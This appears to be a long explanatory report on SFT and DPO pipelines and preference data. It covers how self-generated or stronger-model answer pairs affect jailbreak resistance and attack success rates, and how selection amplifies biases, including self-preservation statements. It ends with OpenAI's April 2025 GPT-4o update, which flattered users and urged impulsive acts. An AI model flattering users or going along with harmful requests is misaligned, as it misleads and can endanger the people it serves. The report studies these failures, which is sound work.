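The tool-use dataset is one of the largest in the SFT stage, but it supplies no preference pairs for DPO. If the shop's assistant had to issue refunds through the payment system, this mix would give it many examples of using tools but few or no comparisons between a correct refund and a mistaken one.

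### Preparing the data

Suppose the shop chooses an open-weight model and writes a script that repeats the whole run each month. The script first has to make sure it uses the right version of the data. An engineer might once have picked a file by name and date. The script can instead compute the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character, and stop if the hash doesn't match the one on record.

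Dataset versions are easy to confuse, even for careful developers. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for methods that try to tell whether a text was in a model's training data, notes that Ai2's paper on OLMo 2 reports 939,104 prompts in one of its SFT datasets, while the published file has 939,344. The extra 240 prompts probably make little difference to the model, but someone repeating the work can't be sure of having the same file.

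Next the script removes duplicates. If four hundred customers asked about the last delivery date before Christmas, the model would otherwise train on that question four hundred times. A program can find exact copies by comparing hashes, and near copies by looking for runs of words that two messages share. An engineer still has to decide how much overlap is too much, but no longer reads through the messages. The same comparison can find training questions that also appear in the tests, which would inflate the score.

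Matching words can miss overlap between the training and test sets. OpenAI's example splits its 500 pairs into 400 for training, 50 for validation and 50 for testing without shuffling them, so the generated questions stay in the order of the originals they came from. As a result, 49 of the 50 test questions derive from one original about faster delivery, and that original is in the training set. A search for shared phrases might well find nothing wrong, because the script asks for related questions that aren't paraphrases. The test would measure the model's tone on delivery questions and include almost nothing on warranties and returns. Shuffling would widen the coverage but put questions closely related to every test question into training. The shop would do better to hold back several original questions for testing, along with everything generated from them.

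The next step is filtering, which people once did by reading samples and deleting the bad ones. For some of the OLMo 2 models, Ai2 added two filters to the SFT data, and the resulting dataset has 73,206 fewer prompts. One filter removes prompts that mention an explicit date cutoff. Models trained on those prompts had invented cutoff dates for their own knowledge and started answers with "As an AI language model...". A script can now apply this filter every time, but someone first had to notice the fault in a trained model.

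The other filter replaces a person checking the answers to machine-written maths problems. For each problem, a model produces five answers, and the script keeps the problem only if a majority agree. This reduces wrong answers in the training data but can't remove them all. If a model makes the same mistake on a problem 30% of the time, and the five attempts are independent, three or more will agree on the wrong answer about 16% of the time. The shop could use the same method to check refund amounts, but calculating them from the order records would be safer.

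### Running SFT and DPO

OpenAI advises customers to run SFT on a subset of the preferred answers, then start DPO from the resulting model. It says this makes training more stable, because a model that already gives roughly the right answers needs smaller changes during DPO. OpenAI asks only that the subset be of good quality and cover a representative range of tasks. An experienced support agent could pick the shop's best replies, but in a monthly run the script would more likely take those that a judge model rated highest. Any bias in the judge's ratings would then affect SFT as well as DPO.

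Neither company's worked example includes SFT. When Microsoft introduced DPO for GPT-4o, it let customers start from either the standard model or one that had already been through SFT.

These scripts also set the number of passes through the data in advance, whereas an engineer could watch the results and stop training when they no longer improve. OpenAI's example makes two passes and updates the weights after every eight pairs, so its 400 training pairs produce 100 updates. Microsoft's makes three passes and updates after every pair, which would produce 1,200 updates on the same file. The size of each update also matters, and Microsoft's example leaves it at the service's default rate.

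The script can now load or generate the preference pairs. If the answers come from the shop's own SFT model, the script has to wait until SFT has finished. The shop's staff originally read both answers and chose one, but in the Good Vibes example, the script is set to prefer the friendly answer before the model has written either. If that answer promised a refund the company didn't owe, the script would still record it as the preferred one. A judge model with the returns policy in its instructions might catch this, though it would also make mistakes.

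DPO then starts from the SFT model, with a frozen copy as the reference. An engineer used to select the SFT checkpoint, but a script now passes its identifier from one job to the next. A wrong identifier may not cause an error, because DPO can run from almost any compatible model and the loss will probably still fall. Since the reference model never changes, software can compute and store its log-probabilities once for every answer, which leaves more memory for training.

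The remaining choice is beta. OpenAI's service accepts values from 0 to 2 and sets one automatically if the user doesn't choose one. *Fine-Tuning Techniques* recommends starting around 1 for most purposes, but its example uses 0.1. At 0.1, the model has to move ten times as far from the reference to reach the same margin as at 1.

Microsoft's example doesn't set beta. This is convenient, but it leaves the provider to decide how closely training keeps the model to its earlier behaviour, including its refusal of dangerous requests. A business that only wants friendlier replies may not realise that beta also affects those refusals.

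### Testing, accepting and recording the model

In OpenAI's example, GPT-4.1 is the judge model and scores each reply from 0 to 4 for energy and friendliness. The original model averaged 2.525 on the test questions, and DPO raised this by 0.45. The example sets a pass mark of 2, which the judge's instructions define as a pleasant reply without obvious enthusiasm. This would be a weak release gate because the original model's average was already above it. Requiring each new model to beat the previous one by a minimum amount would be more useful.

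The scoring instructions don't mention accuracy. OpenAI prints one pair of replies to a customer who asks about faster delivery for a package that is still being processed. The original model replied that this depends on the store's policies. After DPO, the model replied that there was "a good chance we can upgrade your delivery speed". The second reply is warmer and may be right, but the model had no information about the company's delivery policy. The example illustrates how a reply could score higher on this test by promising more, though one example can't establish that training made the model less accurate.

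Microsoft's example tests the new model with a single request, to explain machine learning in simple terms, and doesn't compare the reply with the original model's. A Microsoft lab exercise, *DPO Fine-Tuning the Adventure Works Trail Guide*, trains an assistant that recommends walking trails. Its test is more careful, measuring the share of replies with an acceptable tone before and after DPO.

Until this step was automated, an engineer might have read fifty replies and asked a colleague for a second opinion before accepting or rejecting a checkpoint. Now a script compares the checkpoint's scores with thresholds, as in the release gates described earlier, and either deploys the new model or keeps the old one. OpenAI also tests each model fine-tuned on its service in 13 safety categories and blocks deployment if too many answers in any category fail.

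The last step is to log the run. A script can automatically record the data hash, code version, starting checkpoint, settings and test results, which an engineer would once have had to write in a notebook. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which reran the post-training of an OLMo 2 model, shows the value of such a record. The researchers recorded the version of Ai2's code they used and the script that ran each stage. Their SFT settings matched those of Ai2's logged run except for the starting model, one other setting, file paths and some bookkeeping. The checkpoint that Ai2 had started from wasn't public.

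The reinforcement learning stage was harder to reconstruct because Ai2 hadn't published the logged settings or the code version. Its experiment names gave learning rates of 7 × 10⁻⁷ and 9 × 10⁻⁷, while the published commands used 5 × 10⁻⁷. The researchers used the value in the commands, but the original rate may have been up to 1.8 times as high. Even one of Ai2's most open models has gaps like this, so the shop should not expect to work out from file names, six months later, why its assistant began promising refunds. On a hosted service, it could record only its own files and whatever the provider reported.

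### Customer feedback and coding agents

A monthly run needs new data, and the obvious source is the assistant's own conversations. If a member of staff corrects the model's draft reply before the shop sends it, the script could save the correction as the chosen answer and the draft as the rejected one, with no extra work for staff. Customer ratings are more plentiful but less reliable, since a customer may well give a thumbs up to a false promise of a refund. After a few months of training on these conversations, the model's own replies would determine much of its next training data.

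Parts of such a loop are already in common use. WildChat, which is part of the Olmo 3 data, consists of conversations between real users and a deployed chatbot, although the collection doesn't grow after each release. OpenAI's example tests replies retrieved from the platform's log of recent responses, and a company could collect its replies to customers in much the same way. To turn those replies into preference pairs, the company would still need a rule for deciding which answer was better.

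Coding agents, which are language models that can write and run programs, can also start the script for the user. Microsoft publishes a fine-tuning "skill", a package of instructions that such an agent can load. It covers preparing and checking the data, choosing a method (SFT, DPO or reinforcement fine-tuning), submitting and monitoring jobs, and testing and deploying the result. For reinforcement fine-tuning, it also covers setting pass thresholds.

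The shop's owner could in principle ask an agent to make the assistant friendlier and get back a deployed model. A list of functions doesn't show how well agents do this. Whatever the agent's ability, if it prepares the pairs, chooses the tests and decides whether the model passes, a misunderstanding at the start can affect all three. In the earlier routine, an engineer wrote the tests and a separate machine ran them. The shop could keep that separation by storing its safety tests and thresholds where the agent can't change them.

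### OpenAI's withdrawal from fine-tuning

OpenAI is closing one of the simplest services for this work. *Deprecations*, its list of planned shutdowns, originally gave 6 January 2027 as the last date for new fine-tuning jobs. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026), published on a small technology site, quotes a later OpenAI notice that moves the date to 15 December 2026.

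| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never run fine-tuning can't start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that haven't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can't create new jobs |
| 23 October 2026 | Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano stop working |
| 15 December 2026 | No more new self-serve jobs for anyone (previously 6 January 2027) |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini leave the service, along with fine-tuned versions of them |

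OpenAI had told customers that their fine-tuned models would keep running until it retired the underlying base models. On 14 October it announced the January shutdown, giving customers three months' notice, although OpenAI promises at least six for generally available models (Digital Matters, *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14*, 2026). A model that a customer trains on 15 December would work for 30 days. OpenAI's DPO guide lists only the three GPT-4.1 models, all of which will be unavailable by mid-January. OpenAI is applying the same rule to fine-tuned versions of the models it plans to retire in April 2027.

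The suggested replacement for all four models is GPT-6 Luna. A customer can't transfer its fine-tuning to the new model, but it can keep its preference pairs and test questions, which are probably more valuable.

Microsoft has tried to attract some of these customers by inviting them to bring their data to Foundry and start fine-tuning GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini there by 31 March 2026. It planned to continue training for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o until at least the end of September 2026, and to keep deployed models running until 31 March 2027. That is about eleven weeks longer than OpenAI, so Foundry offers users of this model only a temporary extension.

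OpenAI has not said how the closure will affect safety, but it seems likely to shift more responsibility for testing to the companies that use the models. While OpenAI trained and hosted fine-tuned models, it could test and block them even if the customer had run no safety tests. Microsoft will be able to do the same for customers that move to Foundry. Customers that go back to writing instructions for a standard OpenAI model won't have altered weights to check. But a company that trains an open-weight model on its own machines can deploy it without anyone else having tested it.

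This may matter less for companies with experienced engineers. OpenAI always told customers to run their own tests as well, and a general safety check was unlikely to detect a false promise about refunds. Engineers with access to the weights can also track the probability of the chosen answers and compare any two checkpoints, long after a hosted service would have retired the base model. They will need their own testing software, since OpenAI also scheduled its Evals product to close on 30 November.

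The kitchen shop is in a weaker position because, although it has plenty of questions about parcels and mixer bowls, it probably has no collection of dangerous requests and nobody whose job is to write one. If its monthly script tests only for friendliness, a model that no longer refuses to explain the lid lock could pass and go live the same day.

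## Pairs written by other models, 2023 to 2025

At the kitchen shop, the SFT model wrote both answers in each preference pair and the staff chose between them. Staff can't compare several hundred thousand pairs, so since 2023 many developers who need that many have used language models to compare the answers. Many also take answers from other models, which may write better than the model being trained. How developers combine these answers can affect the trained model's safety. In experiments published in 2025, one model gave harmful answers to 3% of harmful requests after training on its own answers, and to 62% when the chosen answers came from a larger model.

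### A pool of models and a judge

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) argued that open-source developers made little use of preference training mainly because they lacked data. Limited money, time and knowledge restricted how many answers people could compare, and the public datasets were small or covered only a few tasks. A judge model costs less than human labelling, and its labels should improve as models do.

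UltraFeedback contains 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. For each prompt, four models answered, drawn at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from small open models to GPT-4. GPT-4 then scored each answer from 1 to 5 for following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave its reasons. It read the four answers together, which was meant to keep the scoring consistent. This produced almost 256,000 scored answers, and a developer can make a pair from any two answers to the same prompt with different scores. Audits later found errors in some of the labels.

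Cui and colleagues also anticipated that if one family of models always wrote the best answers, a model trained on the pairs could learn to imitate that family's style without learning what made the answers good. They therefore included several sizes of model from the same family. An answer in the style of Llama 2 might come from the version with 7 billion parameters or the one with 70 billion, so answers in that style would win some comparisons and lose others.

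Ai2 used a similar method for Tülu 3, with 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o as the judge. The labels cost about $10,000, according to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025). A small contract with human raters costs about fifty times as much in Lambert's example. In a more recent version, described in *Thomson* (2026), a judge model compares answers in pairs, and the answers must come from models outside the judge's family, in case it favours answers from within it.

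### A stronger model's answer over a weaker one's

A developer can skip the judge and always choose the stronger model's answer. The rejected answer often comes from the model being trained, so each pair compares that model's current output with one that is probably better. The shop could send its customers' questions to a large commercial model, then mark those replies as chosen and its own model's replies as rejected. It would need only one outside answer per question and no labelling.

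Both answers in a pair can also come from models other than the one being trained. Geng and colleagues took the chosen answers from a small model and the rejected ones from an even smaller model in the same family. They argued that a chosen answer doesn't have to be good, as long as it is better than the rejected one.

They illustrated this with the number of bold headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote about 5.9 headings per answer. After SFT on answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. But after DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two, it wrote an average of 81.1, and in some answers it turned nearly every word into a heading. The model had learned that more headings were better, not that three was the right number.

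The same approach worked on a realistic task, in which the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer answers from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to those from one with 1.5 billion. The trained model matched Tülu 3's average on 11 benchmarks without needing a judge to rate the answers in its preference data, and generating the chosen answers took about 6% of the computation. Ai2 then adopted the method for the Think models in *Olmo 3*, pairing answers from Qwen3 32B with answers from Qwen3 0.6B. Further SFT on the larger model's answers had made the Think model worse, but pairing them with the smaller model's answers improved it.

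### The model's own answers

The remaining option is to generate several answers from the SFT model and let a judge model or reward model pick the best and worst, so the chosen answer is always something the model can already produce. In *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), for example, the judge scores each answer to a safety prompt from 1 to 5, and the developers keep a pair only if the best answer scores above 3 and beats the worst by at least one point.

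Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, give a practical reason for this. While training a small model at the Chinese video company Bilibili, they compared two sets of chosen answers, refusals written by people and refusals the SFT model wrote when its system message told it to refuse. The human-written refusals were very unlike the model's own writing, and training towards them made the model refuse too often and forget other skills. The team used the model's own refusals, which did not have these effects. The report doesn't give refusal rates for the comparison.

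Whether a model becomes more helpful by training on its own answers or on other models' answers seems to depend on the model. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, taking the other models' answers from UltraFeedback and labelling both sets with a reward model. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained 9.5 percentage points in length-controlled win rate from its own answers and 3.1 from UltraFeedback's. Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model that had only been through SFT, gained 5.6 from its own and 12.7 from UltraFeedback's. After that first round on UltraFeedback's answers, Zephyr also gained more from its own. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model needs varied answers early in preference training and high-quality ones later.

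### The "More is Less" experiments

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how these choices affect safety in six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They first ran SFT on each model with 50,000 examples from UltraFeedback and 50,000 from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. They then ran DPO on 10,000 SafeRLHF prompts, with a beta of 0.1 and three passes through the data. They built the pairs in seven ways but used the same prompts each time.

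To measure safety, they gave each trained model 100 harmful requests from the public AdvBench set. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Average attack success rate | Range across the six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the model's own answers | Worst of the model's own answers | 14% | 1–29% |
| Best from a pool of 11 models | Worst from the same pool | 22% | 4–39% |
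| Preferred by people in SafeRLHF | Rejected by people in SafeRLHF | 26% | 4–41% |
| Best from a pool of the six models | Worst from the same pool | 28% | 3–45% |
| GPT-4o's answer | The model's own answer | 54% | 30–66% |
| A larger model's answer | The model's own answer | 55% | 33–69% |
| Preferred by people in SafeRLHF | The model's own answer | 57% | 31–69% |

A reward model picked the best and worst answers. For all six models, self-generated pairs gave the lowest attack success rate, and the three methods that always used the model's own answer as the rejected one gave the highest rates. A repeat with prompts from another safety dataset, HH-RLHF, gave similar results.

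Wang and colleagues single out the use of stronger models as the worst choice, but their figures suggest that the rejected answer mattered a great deal. The answers that people had preferred in SafeRLHF came from models based on Alpaca, an early open model, not from GPT-4o, yet they did at least as badly when paired with the model's own answers. The average rate was 57% for those pairs and 26% when the same preferred answers kept their original rejected partners.

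The choice of method made much less difference to general ability. Each model's average score on five benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and truthfulness varied by no more than two percentage points between methods, though some individual scores changed more. Mistral-7B-v0.3 scored 37% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, with GPT-4o's answers as the chosen ones, against 47% with UltraFeedback's original pairs. A higher score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, offset this difference (50% against 39%).

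The benchmark results also come from separate training runs that used UltraFeedback prompts, so they don't establish that a model trained on the safety pairs would have kept its general ability while becoming less safe. They do suggest that a team could test a method on ordinary data, see no problem and then use it for safety training, where it works badly.

### Learning who wrote the answer

Wang and colleagues propose that DPO trained the model to identify which model wrote an answer. When GPT-4o wrote every chosen answer, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, whereas it fell slowly on self-generated pairs. They also trained a linear classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. It separated GPT-4o's answers from the model's own almost perfectly, but in self-generated pairs the scores of chosen and rejected answers overlapped.

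Suppose the shop takes its chosen answers from a commercial model that opens every reply with "Thanks for reaching out!". When asked about the pressure cooker's lid lock, both models might refuse, or both might explain how to defeat it. Either way, the shop's model can lower the loss by copying the greeting. Once the greeting has produced a wide margin, the pair has little further influence on training, so the model can learn little from it about the lid lock.

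Results on mathematics problems suggest that a model trained with DPO can learn something other than what the labels are supposed to represent. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) compared preference pairs with every combination of right and wrong answers. The trained model's score rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% in every case, even when the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one was right.

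In the safety experiments, attack success rates were lowest when the classifier could separate chosen from rejected answers moderately well. They were higher when the pairs were easy to separate. They were also higher when the classifier could hardly tell the answers apart, perhaps because those answers hardly differed in safety or the labels were inconsistent. This is a correlation across datasets that also differed in other ways.

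Wang and colleagues then tried to remove the most obvious clues from the pairs that combined SafeRLHF's preferred answers with the model's own. The attack success rate before any changes was 51%. This matches the result for Llama-2-7B, so they probably ran the controls only on that model.

| Change to the pairs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Matched average length | 49% |
| Removed formatting such as list markers and speaker labels | 60% |
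| Kept only pairs with equal relevance to the prompt | 53% |

None of these changes solved the problem. Each addressed only one kind of clue, so the model could still have used another, such as vocabulary or sentence structure. The style explanation fits the training curves and the classifier results, but nobody has identified the feature the models learned.

Mislabelled pairs could also explain much of the result. The three worst methods rejected the model's own answer without checking it. All six models had already trained on 50,000 safety examples, so some of the rejected answers were presumably good refusals, and DPO would have made them less likely. If the chosen answer was a similar refusal, likelihood displacement could have reduced its probability too. The four better methods all used a reward model or people to choose between the answers. Wang and colleagues describe versions of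 the pairings with GPT-4o and larger models in which a reward model made the choice, but their full table of attack success rates has no separate rows for these versions, so it is hard to separate the effect of which model wrote the answers from the effect of checking the labels.

### How strong the safety result is

For three of the six models, self-generated pairs outperformed pairs from the pool of 11 models by only two or three percentage points, or two or three replies on the 100 test prompts. Self-generated pairs outperformed the pairings that always rejected the model's own answer by 29 to 59 points, which is far too large and consistent a difference to be chance.

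The attack success rate may measure a model's willingness to go along with a request more than its ability to give useful help. One test request was for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities, and its purpose was not disguised. GPT-4o gave the maximum harm score to three replies that described what such a script should do but contained no code.

Wang and colleagues also counted an attack as successful if the reply lacked certain refusal phrases. By this measure, the pool of 11 models did better than self-generated pairs, with an average success rate of 36% against 54%. GPT-4o's verdicts are probably the better guide, because a keyword search misses unusually worded refusals, but the order of the two best methods depends on the measure used. The three direct pairings had the highest average rates by both measures. Wang and colleagues report no results for the models after SFT alone,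 so it isn't clear whether these pairings made the models less safe or only failed to make them safer.

Geng and colleagues did test the model before DPO. In the table below, higher scores are safer, and a jailbreak is an adversarial prompt.

| Training of Tülu-3-8B | Refusal of unsafe requests | Resistance to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 96.2 | 90.1 |
| DPO on the judged Tülu 3 pairs | 95.6 | 79.1 |
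| DPO on Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 96.1 | 89.2 |
| DPO on Llama 3B over 1B | 96.5 | 82.0 |
| DPO on Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 96.3 | 74.7 |

Training on each of the four datasets lowered resistance to jailbreaks, in one case by more than 15 points, but hardly changed how often openly unsafe requests were refused. A release gate that tested only openly unsafe requests would have missed the drop in jailbreak resistance.

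Geng and colleagues suspect that the Tülu 3 prompts, which all four datasets shared, produced few useful comparisons about safety. For the worst result, they add that the Qwen model with 3 billion parameters was easier to jailbreak than the smaller Qwen model, so the trained model may have learned bad behaviour directly from the pairs. This can't explain all of the declines, because the larger Llama model was harder to jailbreak than the smaller one.

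### Results from later models

Preference pairs written by other models don't always reduce safety. In *Olmo 3*, the safety score of the 7-billion-parameter Think model rose from 65.8 after SFT to 67.7 after DPO. Qwen models had written both answers in every pair, so DPO wasn't constantly teaching the Think model to move away from its own replies. About 12,000 of the 200,000 prompts came from safety datasets.

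Using the model's own answers does not guarantee success either. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports three failed attempts to use DPO to stop a small Brazilian Portuguese model from complying with harmful requests. One attempt used outside pairs and another used self-generated ones. The report attributes the failures to the small dataset and the model's strong tendency to comply, and warns developers not to treat a good training margin as evidence of safer behaviour.

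The best recent test of the style explanation comes from Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They studied pairs in which one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one. Suppose a feature such as bullet points appears in a share p of the first model's answers and a share q of the second's. Someone who tried to guess the chosen answer from that feature alone, tossing a coin when it didn't help, would be right with probability

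½ + ½ × |p − q|

If the shares are 80% and 20%, the guess is right 80% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't reduce this figure.

In practice the clues were strong. On maths questions, a classifier that looked only at formatting scored 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. The researchers also compared these datasets with one in which a judge ranked answers from many models. Training on the judged pool raised OLMo2-1B's average benchmark score by 4.8 points, while training on pairs from two models lowered it by an average of 0.1 points. Answers drawn from nine models without a judge gave worse results than the judged pool, but better results than two-model pairs in three of the four models trained.

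Curci and colleagues tested general ability, not safety, and the largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. Still, their results help explain why the pools did better than the direct pairings in the "More is Less" experiments. Using many writers doesn't seem harmful in itself. The greater risk is that the same writer always wins, which Cui and colleagues tried to avoid in 2023. If the shop wants to use a commercial model's replies, it should let its own model's replies win whenever they are better.

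### When the better answers carry a bias

Self-generated pairs remove the difference between writers, but good answers from a single model can still share an unwanted feature. Suppose the shop's SFT model learned from an agent who wrote excellent replies and always recommended one brand of pan. Replies that mention the brand will tend to be better, so the staff will choose them for their accuracy, and DPO will make the model recommend the brand more often.

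In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) showed this with a model they had trained to give better answers when it used the word "AI". GPT-4.1 ranked the model's answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the resulting pairs, only the chosen answer contained the word, and in 0.1% only the rejected one did. After DPO, the share of answers containing "AI" rose from 19% to 100%.

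When GPT-4.1, the judge, compared answers with otherwise similar content, it chose the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. Using an unbiased judge therefore doesn't solve the problem, although a judge that passes on its own traits can make it worse.

Selecting for quality increased bias even when the two were only weakly linked. In a separate test without DPO, the researchers sampled answers from a model whose biased answers were only slightly better than its others, and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Choosing from 16 answers instead of taking the first raised the share of biased answers from 11% to 33%. The share did not rise when they removed the link between quality and bias. The same kind of selection also amplified sexist claims, brand promotion and statements about self-preservation in models trained to link those with quality. Reward models designed to ignore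 irrelevant features either failed to stop the increase or lost much of the improvement in quality.

Hahm and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training creates links strong enough to cause this. The shop could look for such a link by counting how often a brand name appears in its chosen and rejected answers, but this only works for features that someone has thought to check.

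## The GPT-4o update that passed its release checks, April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI had trained it with SFT and reinforcement learning, not DPO. The case is still relevant to DPO because part of the reward came from users' approval, which preference pairs can record just as easily. It is also unusually well documented. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, describes the checks the update had to pass and the result of each.

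A sycophantic model tends to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is false or unwise. It may agree with a mistake, drop a correct answer when the user objects, or praise a poor plan. The April version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. One user jokingly pitched a cafe that would serve soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the New York Times investigation that reported this exchange, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

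### A reward from users' ratings

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals. These reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's published rules for model behaviour), and whether users like it. The weight on each signal shapes the finished model. Engineers often test small changes to training separately, then combine them into one candidate model.

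The April candidate combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose a customer of the kitchen shop wrongly believes she is still entitled to a refund. The main reward gives a polite correction 0.9 and a reply that agrees with her 0.5. A reward based on customers' ratings gives the correction 0.3 and the agreeing reply 0.8.

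| Weight on main reward | Weight on ratings | Correction | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| 65% | 35% | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Suppose two engineers each propose a change that moves 15 points of weight to the ratings. If each change is tested separately, the response that corrects the user still scores higher, but when both are in place, the response that agrees with the user does. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI did not give its real weights.

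In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the ratings, and that this model was too easy to exploit. He also quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. A customer who rates the reply to her own complaint has a stake in the refund, unlike the shop's staff when they compare two replies.

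OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, and it reported no experiment that removed only the new reward. The Times reporters offer some support for the diagnosis, writing that the teams who examined the model afterwards found that training had put too much weight on conversations users liked. How much the other changes contributed is unknown.

### What each check reported

The first check was a set of offline evaluations, which ran the model on fixed datasets to test mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, including those on behaviour. None of the deployment tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but the company had not made their work part of the release process. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according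 to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

OpenAI also ran safety evaluations, which could block a release. These mostly tested for direct harm by a malicious user, but they also covered high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health. OpenAI had some tests for hallucination and deception but used them mainly to track progress. Someone who asks for an opinion on a cereal cafe isn't attacking the model, and an encouraging reply breaks no rule about dangerous content, so even a perfect refusal rate would not have shown whether the model gave such replies.

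Expert testers also talked to the model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", the only check that picked up the problem. Some testers said the behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about a change in tone and style, but OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The Times, however, cites three employees who said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. But if the decision-makers knew about it, the missing test only partly explains why the update was released.

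Finally, OpenAI ran a small A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. Such tests compare ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Four employees told the Times that users preferred answers from the candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily.

The A/B test was the least independent of the four checks because it measured whether users approved of the model, and OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval. Using one judge model both to label the training data and to test the result has the same weakness.

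OpenAI had good test results but a few people were uneasy about the model, and it chose to release it. It later described this as "the wrong call". Lambert finds the decision easy to understand, because researchers spend their careers improving measurable scores, and holding back a release over a qualitative objection feels risky. He thinks OpenAI made training more complex faster than it improved its tests, and he rejects the suspicion that the company wanted a flattering model.

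### Four days in April

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. It watched usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night engineers changed ChatGPT's system prompt, which reduced the harm without retraining. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter explanation.

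The version that OpenAI restored, known as GG, was itself sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had complained publicly about "the last couple of" updates, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. The company kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Any release check that compares a new model only with the previous one can pass faults that the previous one already had. A sycophancy test set to GG's level would have stopped HH, but it would have treated GG's flattery as acceptable.

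The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The sycophantic version HH was live for only a few days, so it can't account for most of these cases, and a list of cases doesn't establish what caused each crisis. Still, the cases make it hard to dismiss excessive agreement as a fault of tone.

### How much of the problem comes from approval

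Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference training makes a model agree more often with false beliefs. They start from the penalised objective described earlier, which has the same optimum as DPO. Let p be the share of the reference model's answers that agree with a user's mistake. After ideal training, that share changes by

p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

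where m₁ is the average of exp(reward / β) over the answers that agree, m₀ is the same average over the answers that don't, and Z is the average over all answers. Agreement increases whenever m₁ is larger than m₀.

Suppose the shop's SFT model agrees with a mistaken customer 20% of the time, and every reply that agrees has a reward 0.2 higher than every correction. With a beta of 0.1, the share of replies that agree rises to 65%, but with a beta of 0.5 it rises only to 27%. If the SFT model had agreed just 1% of the time, a beta of 0.1 would bring the share to about 7%. A small bias in the ratings can therefore do much more damage when the SFT model already often agrees with mistaken customers.

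Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers has a similar effect, as in the selection experiments described earlier. Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement, and that behaviour drifted in every configuration they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising.

The GPT-4o update does not show that preference training causes most sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. Two went through DPO and the third, SmolLM3, went through a related method called APO. The table gives their sycophancy scores in per cent after SFT and then after preference training.

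| Behaviour | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer under pressure | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Protects the user's self-image | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Every model's score after SFT alone was at least 92% of its score after preference training. The largest later increase was in OLMo 3's opinion score, which rose by 11.7 points during the final reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

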